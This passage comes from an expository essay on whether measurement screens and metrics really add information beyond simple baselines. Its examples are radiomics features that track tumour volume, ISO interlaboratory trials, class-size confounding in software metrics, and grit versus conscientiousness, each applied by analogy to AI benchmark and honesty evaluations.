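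The two groups were scanned differently, so the comparison can't show that the type of cancer was responsible. The lung patients had their two scans 15 minutes apart, in slices 1.25 mm thick. The rectal patients had theirs 5 to 19 days apart, in slices 5 mm thick, and for 17 of them the tube current changed between scans. Converting all the images to the same resolution made little difference, which suggests that slice thickness wasn't the main cause. The tumours may also have changed during the longer wait. If so, the screen would have rejected some features because they correctly detected that change.

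*Repeatability and prognostic value of radiomic features* found a smaller difference between two other cancers. In CT scans, 45.0% of features were highly repeatable in upper throat cancer and 25.1% in oesophageal cancer. In PET scans of oesophageal cancer, 49.0% of features were highly repeatable. A list of stable features is therefore of limited use without a description of the patients and scans it came from, and van Timmeren and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new study.

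### The signature that measured tumour volume

In 2014 Hugo Aerts and colleagues published the best-known signature in radiomics. They divided 440 features into four categories and picked one from each for its stability and ability to predict survival. The four were energy (brightness), compactness (shape), grey-level non-uniformity (texture) and a filtered version of the texture feature. The signature predicted survival in lung cancer and in head and neck cancer, and later studies confirmed it in three more groups of patients.

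In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019), Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, including Aerts, then examined what the signature was measuring. They refitted it on the original lung patients and tested it on patients with head and neck cancer, where its concordance index was 0.64. This index is the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk dies first, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

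For the randomization test, Welch and colleagues shuffled the voxels (the small blocks that make up a three-dimensional image) in every scan, which destroys all texture. They kept each tumour's outline in place and recalculated the features. If the signature depended on texture, its accuracy should have dropped sharply, but on the head and neck patients it was still 0.64, the same as for tumour volume alone.

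This follows from how the features are defined. Energy is the sum of the squared brightness of every voxel inside the outline. Suppose two tumours, of 1,000 and 3,000 voxels, both have an average squared brightness of 100. Their energies are 100,000 and 300,000. After shuffling, the outlines contain random voxels from the rest of the scan, whose average squared brightness is perhaps 60. The energies become about 60,000 and 180,000, so the larger tumour still has three times the energy of the smaller one.

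Grey-level non-uniformity also depends on tumour size, though less obviously. It is calculated by counting the unbroken runs of each shade of grey, squaring each count, adding the squares and dividing by the total number of runs. If a tumour doubles in size and its texture stays the same, every count doubles. The sum of the squares then quadruples and the total number of runs doubles, so the feature doubles.

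In *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, a commentary on the case, Putz and Fietkau (2021) report that this feature correlated with volume at 0.97 in one dataset and 0.99 in the other. Its filtered version reached 0.99 in both, so two of the signature's four features were also near-duplicates of each other. When Welch and colleagues adjusted the features for volume, both the correlations and the predictive power fell. Compactness was the exception, as it correlated with volume at only −0.38 and improved the prediction when added to volume.

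Welch and colleagues concluded that the signature was a surrogate for tumour volume. Putz and Fietkau think this is slightly overstated, because the 2014 paper had compared its signature with volume. Adding the signature to volume raised the concordance index in three groups of patients, from 0.63 to 0.65, 0.68 to 0.69 and 0.65 to 0.68. These gains were statistically significant but small. The re-examination also used different software and a different group of head and neck patients. Volume seems to have accounted for most of what the signature could predict.

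The three later confirmations had not revealed the problem, and could hardly have done so. Large tumours are dangerous in every hospital, so a proxy for tumour size will keep working wherever anyone tests it.

Welch and colleagues recommended that researchers test whether a signature adds accuracy to the clinical factors that doctors already use, and check its features for hidden dependencies and for overlap with each other. They also recommended open-source software, so that other institutions can inspect and repeat the calculation. The shuffled scans and the volume baseline are practical ways to run the first two checks. Similar methods in AI evaluation are the shuffled answers that Krishnappa and colleagues used and the length baselines for hallucination detectors.

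### Why stable features tend to measure size

Welch and colleagues suspected that the selection process was partly to blame, because choosing the most stable and predictive features had favoured those that depend on volume. Later studies give this some support.

*Robustness of pulmonary nodule radiomic features on computed tomography* (Bartholomeus, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 32 lung nodules in 12 patients, who were scanned four times in one session, each time with a different dose of radiation. Of the 100 features calculated from unfiltered images, 15 had an ICC above 0.9. Eight of the top ten are shape features, and the other two are forms of grey-level non-uniformity.

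The ten shape features with ICCs above 0.9 measure size rather than form. They are two versions of volume, the surface area, and seven lengths and diameters. The features that describe form independently of size had lower ICCs, at 0.81 for sphericity, 0.71 for flatness and 0.67 for elongation. Sphericity is closely related to compactness, the one feature in the 2014 signature that clearly added something to volume. A cut-off of 0.9 would have removed sphericity here and kept volume.

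These nodules had a median diameter of 7 mm, so a small change in the outline could easily alter their apparent shape. In the throat tumours that Wang, Zwanenburg and colleagues studied, all fourteen shape features had ICCs above 0.95.

The study of 1,080 features gives a rough estimate of how strongly the screen favors features that track volume. Of the 73 features that correlated with volume at 0.9 or more, about 30 (41%) passed all the stability tests, compared with 108 (11%) of the other 1,007. Features that closely track volume therefore made up 7% of the set before the screen and more than 20% after it.

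Tumour size has an advantage in a test like this because it depends mainly on the outline, so noise inside the image hardly affects it. Tumours also differ greatly in size, which raises the ICC. Response length has similar advantages as an AI metric, since a program can count words without error and models differ a lot in how much they write.

The preference for features that track volume isn't overwhelming, though. In the rectal data, features more correlated with volume tended to be more stable, but only four of the 100 most stable features (apart from volume itself) were closely correlated with it. Most of the features that passed in Jha and colleagues' study were not close substitutes for volume either.

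To fix this, they removed the 30 or so stable features that correlated with volume above 0.9, which left 108. This threshold is probably too high. Energy, a feature in the Aerts signature, had a correlation with volume as low as 0.76 in one dataset, so it would have passed there. Three of the four most stable features among the 108 are non-uniformity measures of a kind that grows with the tumour. A better check would measure how much adding each feature to volume improves the prediction of the outcome.

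### Agreeing on the definitions

Some differences between radiomics studies came from the software rather than the patients or scanners. Two programs could calculate a feature with the same name from the same image and get different numbers, much as different harnesses gave different MMLU scores for the same model. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative, an international collaboration, has worked on this problem since 2016.

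*Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* describes how teams agreed on reference values for radiomics features. In the first phase, 25 teams used their own software to calculate the features from a small artificial image. In the second, 15 teams did the same with a real CT scan of a lung-cancer patient, after processing it in several prescribed ways. At the start, 76.8% of the features in the first phase and 65.4% in the second had matching results from fewer than three teams. The teams worked through the differences in repeated rounds, and by the end 95.1% and 90.6% had matching results from at least six.

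The result was a set of 169 standard features with reference values. Developers of radiomics software can run it on the same images and compare its output with these values. *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Whybra and Zwanenburg, 2024) reports a second project, which set standards for eight types of image filter because filters had been another source of disagreement. Of 486 features calculated from filtered images, 458 were reproducible across nine teams, with the whole 95% interval of the ICC above 0.75.

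*The ImSURE phantoms* explains that the test images in the first project each had a single region to measure. A match on such an image shows that two programs apply the same formula, but not whether the feature stays the same when a patient has a second scan or whether it separates one patient from another. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*, a later review, notes that feature values still vary with the scan settings, image reconstruction, the outline of the region and the software.

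A standard definition doesn't make a feature less redundant. Energy, for example, is still a sum over voxels even when teams agree on its value. The initiative's 76-point reporting guideline covers choices made before and during the calculation, which at least helps other researchers trace a difference to its source.

AI evaluation researchers could copy the method with fairly little effort. A public set of saved model replies with agreed scores would let harness developers test their scoring rules, though it would not reveal differences in how harnesses prompt models.

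### Do screened features predict better?

Screening is worthwhile only if the features it keeps work better in new patients. To test this, Wang, Zwanenburg and colleagues built six models to predict how long patients would survive without their cancer progressing. Five of the models drew only on features above a given ICC (0.5, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9), and the sixth could draw on any feature. Each final model used five features. In two groups of patients from other hospitals, the models with screened features had higher concordance indices on average than the model without screening. *Using high-repeatable radiomic features improves the cross-institutional generalization of prognostic model* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit in oesophageal cancer.

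The throat-cancer result has two weaknesses. The patients used to test the models had also helped determine which features counted as stable, and the paper acknowledges that this may be circular. The paper also evaluates the models partly by the gap between their accuracy in the training data and in new patients. A small gap isn't necessarily good, because a model that gives every patient the same risk would score 0.5 in both groups and have no gap.

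The model with the smallest gap used the 0.5 cut-off, and all five of its features were versions of energy. Energy grows with the number of voxels, so this model may have generalised well for the same reason as the 2014 signature. The paper doesn't report how well tumour volume alone would have done, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from screening out noise and how much from favouring features that track tumour size.

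*External Validation of Robust Radiomic Signature to Predict 2-Year Overall Survival*, a follow-up by the same team to the 1,080-feature study, describes 121 survival models built from the stable features. The best ten gave encouraging results in external patients. This shows that stable features can predict survival, but only a comparison with unscreened features could show that the screening helped.

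Studies that control for tumour size have had mixed results:

- In kidney cancer, a team discarded 473 of 1,160 features because they depended on tumour size, according to *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes*. The final signature still separated patients with different survival, as *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* reports.
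- In lung cancer, *Peritumoral radiomics features predict distant metastasis in locally advanced NSCLC* found that signatures from the tumour and its rim predicted the spread of the disease significantly better than tumour size or volume did.
- In melanoma, *Correlating Radiomic Features of Heterogeneity on CT with Circulating Tumor DNA* tested whether any of 38 features improved on lesion volume as a predictor of the amount of tumour DNA in the blood. None did so significantly after correction for multiple tests, although a small improvement could have gone undetected.

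So radiomics can sometimes measure more than size, and a volume check does not necessarily rule out every measurement. But few of these measurements are used in patient care. In 2020 Fornacon-Wood and colleagues could name only two radiomics products with regulatory approval, one for breast scans and one for lung scans. The later review of the standardisation initiative still describes routine clinical use as limited.

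## How interlaboratory trials, software engineering and psychology screen theirs

Radiomics studies usually compare scans from a few hospitals. Chemists have a more formal way to find out how much laboratories disagree. To measure lead in soil, for example, an organiser splits one batch of soil into identical samples and sends them to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures its sample several times, and all of them follow the same written method.

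### Two standard deviations

The international standard for interlaboratory trials is ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), part of the ISO 5725 series. It distinguishes trueness, how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value, from precision, how close the results are to each other. The basic trial estimates only precision, as one standard deviation for repeatability and another for reproducibility. The reproducibility standard deviation describes single results from different laboratories, so it also includes repeatability noise.

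Here is an invented trial with three laboratories and two repeats each, in milligrams of lead per kilogram of soil:

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| B | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| C | 47 | 49 | 48 |

The two results differ by 2 in every laboratory, which gives a repeatability variance of 2²/2 = 2. The three means are 1 below, 5 above and 4 below the overall mean of 52, so their variance is (1 + 25 + 16)/2 = 21. Some of that is repeat noise. Each mean averages two results, so the noise contributes 2/2 = 1, and the rest comes from real differences between laboratories:

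between-laboratory variance = 21 − 1 = 20

reproducibility variance = 20 + 2 = 22

The standard deviations are therefore 1.4 for repeatability and 4.7 for reproducibility. Two results should differ by more than 2.8 (1.96 × √2) times the relevant standard deviation only about 5% of the time. That limit is 4 within one laboratory and 13 between laboratories. A laboratory that judged the method by its own repeats would overestimate the method's precision more than threefold. Three laboratories are too few for a real trial, because the true spread of laboratory means could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Organisers commonly recruit 8 to 15.

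For a benchmark, the reproducibility standard deviation has two advantages over the ICC. It's in the units of the score, and it doesn't rise just because the panel mixes weak and strong models. An evaluator could state that scores from two laboratories should agree to within, say, six points. The standard deviation may still depend on how high the scores are, since they have less room to vary near 100%. ISO includes methods for relating precision to the average level, so a benchmark trial should use models with a range of abilities.

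ISO also provides tests for outliers. Cochran's test identifies a laboratory whose repeated results vary too much, and Grubbs' tests identify one whose mean is too far from the rest. Discarding outliers can make a method look more precise than it will be in ordinary use. With a benchmark, the outlier may even be the only correct result, for example if every other laboratory uses a harness that cuts off long answers.

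The trial also needs a written method complete enough to follow, which many benchmarks lack. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, the documentation left half of the 72 settings undefined. A trial based on those documents would mostly measure how differently laboratories fill the gaps. That would still be useful, because the organisers could rewrite the instructions and repeat the trial.

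### Testing the laboratories

An ISO 5725 trial tests a method, while proficiency testing uses identical samples to test the laboratories. Each one analyses the sample in its usual way, and the organiser gives it a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. It may come from a reference laboratory, from the known recipe of the sample, or from an average of the participants' results that limits the influence of extreme values. The standard deviation σ is the one the organiser considers acceptable for the purpose. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 means the laboratory should look for a fault. If the assigned value is 52 and σ is 2.5, laboratories A, B and C get z-scores of −0.4, 2.0 and −1.6.

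In the safety institutes' first joint test, Singapore initially scored Llama-3.1 405B at 89.9% on school maths problems, while the median of the three final scores was 96.2%. If σ were 2 points, that first score would have a z-score of about −3.2. Regular proficiency tests could reveal such discrepancies to laboratories that don't compare logs as the institutes did.

An equivalent for AI metrics would need fixed model weights. Every participant should run the same file at the same numerical precision, and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) can confirm that the copies match. Identical samples are easier to supply here than in chemistry, where an organiser has to check that every jar of soil contains the same amount of lead. A model that only its developer hosts would be unsuitable unless the developer guaranteed that nothing changed during the test.

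It would also need tasks that are kept secret until the round begins. Participants who have seen the tasks can adjust their harness until the score looks right, and published tasks may end up in the training data of later models. The organiser would have to release new tasks to everyone at once and write another set for the next round, which makes the scheme expensive.

Finally, it would need independent laboratories that use their own software and don't compare results before the deadline. If most of them share a harness, an assigned value based on the average will include the harness's faults, and the laboratories that share it will all get good z-scores. The organiser could guard against this by also sending out saved replies that people have graded. A laboratory that scores the saved replies correctly but gets a poor z-score with the live model probably has a problem with its prompts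 or generation settings.

### When class size explained the faults

In the late 1990s, software engineers found a problem in their metrics that no proficiency test would have exposed, because a program calculates these metrics from source code and gets the same numbers every time it runs on the same code.

The metrics describe classes, the units of an object-oriented program that combine data with the functions (called methods) that use it. One metric counts how many other classes a class is linked to, and another adds up the complexity of its methods. Several studies had found that classes with high values contained more faults, and many researchers considered the metrics validated. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel objected in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (a 1999 report that led to a 2001 journal article) that almost none of these studies had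 controlled for class size. A long class has more methods and links, and also more places to make a mistake.

They illustrated the problem with made-up data on 220 classes:

| Classes | High coupling, faulty / not faulty | Low coupling, faulty / not faulty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |
| Large | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1 |
| Small | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1 |

Coupling here means links to other classes. The odds of a fault are the number of faulty classes divided by the number without faults, and the odds ratio is the odds for high-coupling classes divided by the odds for low-coupling classes. Coupling makes no difference among large classes alone or among small classes alone, but over all classes the odds ratio is (91/19)/(19/91) = 22.9, which looks like a very strong effect.

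The real data came from 174 classes of a telecommunications framework written in C++. Developers traced failures reported by users to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. For each metric, El Emam and colleagues fitted one logistic regression with the metric alone and another that added lines of code. In this table, the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of a fault change when the metric rises by one standard deviation.

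| Metric | Correlation with size | Odds ratio, metric alone | Odds ratio, controlling for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of methods (WMC) | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods the class can call on (RFC) | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to the parent class (NMA) | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Links to other classes (CBO) | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion (LCOM) | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

After El Emam and colleagues controlled for size, none of the metrics had a statistically significant association with faults. Size was significant in all five models, with odds ratios of 1.9 to 2.8. The team also checked whether some programmers made more mistakes, and the conclusions stayed the same.

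This is strong evidence that the earlier validations had mostly measured the effect of size, but weaker evidence that the metrics contribute nothing. The published coefficient and p-value imply a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 1.9 for the corrected odds ratio for WMC, which includes the original 1.74. When a metric correlates with size at 0.88, little of its variation is independent of size, so any separate effect is hard to detect in 174 classes. El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes, where six design metrics kept significant associations with faults after the same control. They said their results did not settle the question.

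### Confounder or consequence

*Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* (Evanco, 2003) rejected controlling for class size. A confounder has to come before the thing it confounds, as age comes before both grey hair and heart disease, but size does not come before many of the design metrics. An architect may decide that a class should communicate with ten others before anyone writes its code, and the programmers then need more lines to handle those links. If the extra lines bring extra faults, this coupling caused the faults by way of size, and controlling for size removes that part of the effect. Evanco also argued that adding size can produce a badly specified model whose parts are inconsistent with each other.

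*How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) explains a related objection. In real programs, more coupling usually takes more lines, so it makes little sense to predict what happens when coupling rises and the number of lines stays fixed. Critics who raise this objection suggest using the metric or size, whichever predicts better, but not both. This gives the metrics little support, since lines are easy to count.

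The two sides are partly answering different questions. An architect who wants to know whether a highly coupled design will cause trouble should count the faults that arise because the design needs more code. A manager with finished code already knows its size, so a metric helps choose which classes to inspect only if it adds information beyond the line count, regardless of whether size is a cause or a consequence. The same distinction applies to corrections for response length in AI metrics.

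Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, tested how much of each metric's effect runs through size, using 23 systems with 11,444 classes. They concluded that size was a consistent mediator, or intermediate step, only for links to other classes (CBO), where they found mediation in 13 systems. That conclusion depends on an odd rule that counts size as a mediator only if the metric keeps a significant effect of its own after size is added. In Mylyn, four of six metrics lost their effect once size was in the model, and the paper records all four as cases without mediation, although its introduction defines this pattern as complete mediation. In the models that predict the number of defects, the published estimates show that more than half of every metric's effect ran through size in both Mylyn and Xerces, the two systems described in detail.

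The largest re-examination, *Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), is more favourable to the metrics. It compared seven metrics with four measures of how much programmers later changed each method, using about 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects. It reproduced the findings of both sides of the dispute. The metrics predicted changes well when the analysis ignored size. They also seemed to predict changes well when divided by size, a common correction, but the divided metrics still correlated with size, which explained their apparent success.

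Dividing a complexity score by code length can make simpler code look more complex. Cyclomatic complexity, the best-known measure of code complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code, so code without branches scores 1. A four-line method without branches has a complexity of 1/4 = 0.25 per line, while a forty-line method with six paths has only 6/40 = 0.15. The short method scores higher per line because the minimum score of 1 is spread over fewer lines. Evaluators who divide an AI metric by response length can run into the same problem.

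Chowdhury and colleagues included size in their regressions and found that the metrics still helped predict changes. But how useful some metrics were depended on the size of the method. For example, the depth of nested blocks worked better for short methods than for long ones, because it varied too little among the long ones. These results don't contradict the 1999 report, which was about predicting faults in classes rather than changes to methods. Together, the studies support testing each metric against size for each new use.

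Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, applied the size test to programs that use a language model to plan steps and call tools. Part of such a program's logic is in its prompts, which ordinary code metrics ignore. They calculated 52 candidate metrics for 118 components from 18 projects and compared them with signs of maintenance effort in the projects' histories. After controlling for the number of lines, only ten metrics still correlated significantly with those signs, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.40. The correlation for cyclomatic complexity fell to 0.06. The share of conditional instructions in the prompt, which applies the same idea to text, still had a correlation of 0.27.

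If all 52 metrics had been worthless, about two or three would have passed at the 5% level by chance, so the ten that passed probably didn't all do so by chance. The two best metrics kept their effect sizes on 20 components from six new projects. But with so few components, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.72, so the result is only modest support.

Simple baselines can also be hard to beat in software engineering. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 72 fault-prediction studies, which found that ranking modules by size alone did as well as or better than most of the sophisticated models.

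### What a new test adds

In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest recommended that developers of psychological tests show that their tests meet the same kind of standard, called incremental validity, in addition to the convergent and discriminant validity of the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In a clinic, the simpler measure is usually the patient's case history, which the clinic has before it gives any test.

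John Hunsley and Gregory Meyer reviewed the idea forty years later, in 2003. They suggested that a semipartial correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 is a reasonable contribution for a new measure. The square of this correlation is the incremental R-squared, so the new measure would explain an additional 2 to 4% of the variance in the outcome. Larger contributions are hard to achieve because established measures have often explained most of what is predictable, and unreliable measurement of the outcome limits how much more can be explained.

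Detecting small increments requires large samples. A researcher needs about 350 independent people to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.15. The panels described earlier had 10 to 53 AI models, many of them related.

Psychologists worried about redundant tests long before Sechrest. In 1927 Truman Kelley described the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. His main example was "intelligence" and "achievement" tests, which schools bought separately although he estimated that about 90% of what they measured was the same. The opposite mistake, assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, is the jingle fallacy. Separate benchmark scores for "knowledge" and "reasoning" may be a case of jangle, because they rank models so similarly. Bias benchmarks that barely correlate with each other look more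 like jingle.

### Grit and conscientiousness

The best-known modern dispute of this kind concerns grit, which Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. The two parts of their questionnaire cover perseverance of effort and consistency of interests. The obvious alternative to grit is conscientiousness, the "Big Five" personality trait that covers being hard-working, organised and reliable.

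Duckworth and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 between grit and conscientiousness. They found that grit explained, on average, about 4% of the variance in measures of success such as university grades and completing the first summer at the West Point military academy. They also reported that adding grit improved predictions based on conscientiousness.

At West Point, cadets who were one standard deviation above average in grit had about 60% higher odds of completing the summer. If about 95% of cadets complete it anyway, the odds are 19 to 1, and raising them by 60% gives about 30 to 1, or a 97% chance of completing it. Many readers mistakenly took the result to mean that grittier cadets were 60% more likely to complete the summer.

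In 2017 Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms combined 88 independent samples with 66,807 people. After correcting for unreliability, grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.84 and with academic performance at only 0.18. A separate meta-analysis by Arthur Poropat had put the correlation between conscientiousness and academic performance at about 0.22. If grit were related to grades only through conscientiousness, it should correlate with them at

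0.84 × 0.22 = 0.185

The observed correlation is almost exactly that, so overall grit seems to add nothing here. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples.

A study of 4,642 British twins aged 16 measured grit, personality and exam grades in the same people. Personality, mainly conscientiousness, explained about 6% of the variance in grades, and grit added little. The observed correlation between perseverance and conscientiousness was only 0.53, but the genetic correlation was 0.86, so largely the same genetic differences influence both. Anyone looking only at the observed correlation could easily have underestimated the overlap.

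Credé and colleagues found, however, that one part of grit, perseverance of effort, still helped to predict academic performance after they controlled for conscientiousness. The other part, consistency of interests, was a weaker predictor, and averaging the two had obscured the predictive value of perseverance. An AI safety score that averages several tests could fail a redundancy screen for the same reason, so evaluators should screen the parts as well as the total.

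In another West Point study, published in 2019, Duckworth and colleagues found that grit helped to predict which of more than 11,000 cadets would complete the summer training. They compared grit with cognitive and physical ability, but not with conscientiousness. The result is evidence that grit improves on predictions from an entrance exam and a fitness test, but it doesn't show whether grit is just conscientiousness under another name (the jangle fallacy).

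### Which conditions hold for AI models

Each field relies on conditions that AI evaluators may not have:

| Condition | Interlaboratory trials | Software metrics | Psychological tests | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable samples | Usually, after checks on the material | Yes, for a fixed version of the code | Roughly, over weeks or months | Yes for downloaded weights, often not for hosted models |
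| Large, independent population | Often 8 to 15 laboratories | Thousands of classes, though the same people write many of them | Thousands of mostly unrelated people | A few dozen models from fewer developers, and few independent evaluators |
| Agreed outcome | Sometimes a reference value | Recorded faults or changes | Grades, job performance, completed training | Correct answers on exam questions, rarely anything comparable for honesty or safety |

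The interlaboratory trial is the easiest design to copy, because it needs only stable samples and enough laboratories to estimate precision. Open models can serve as the samples, and universities and companies could join the safety institutes as laboratories. The trial can't establish the trueness of an honesty score, because no model's true honesty is known.

The study design from software engineering suits metrics that score single responses, such as hallucination detectors. Each response is a case, as each class is in a software study, and people can check thousands of responses for errors. The evaluator should repeat the analysis for several models, much as Chowdhury and colleagues analysed each project separately, because responses from the same model tend to have similar patterns.

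A metric that gives one score to a whole model is closer to a personality test, and AI evaluators are at the greatest disadvantage with this kind of metric. Training hundreds of variants of one model would not effectively enlarge the panel if they all behaved alike. The lack of outcome data is an even more basic problem. Unless someone records deception after release, evaluators cannot measure how much an honesty score improves predictions of it, however many models they test.
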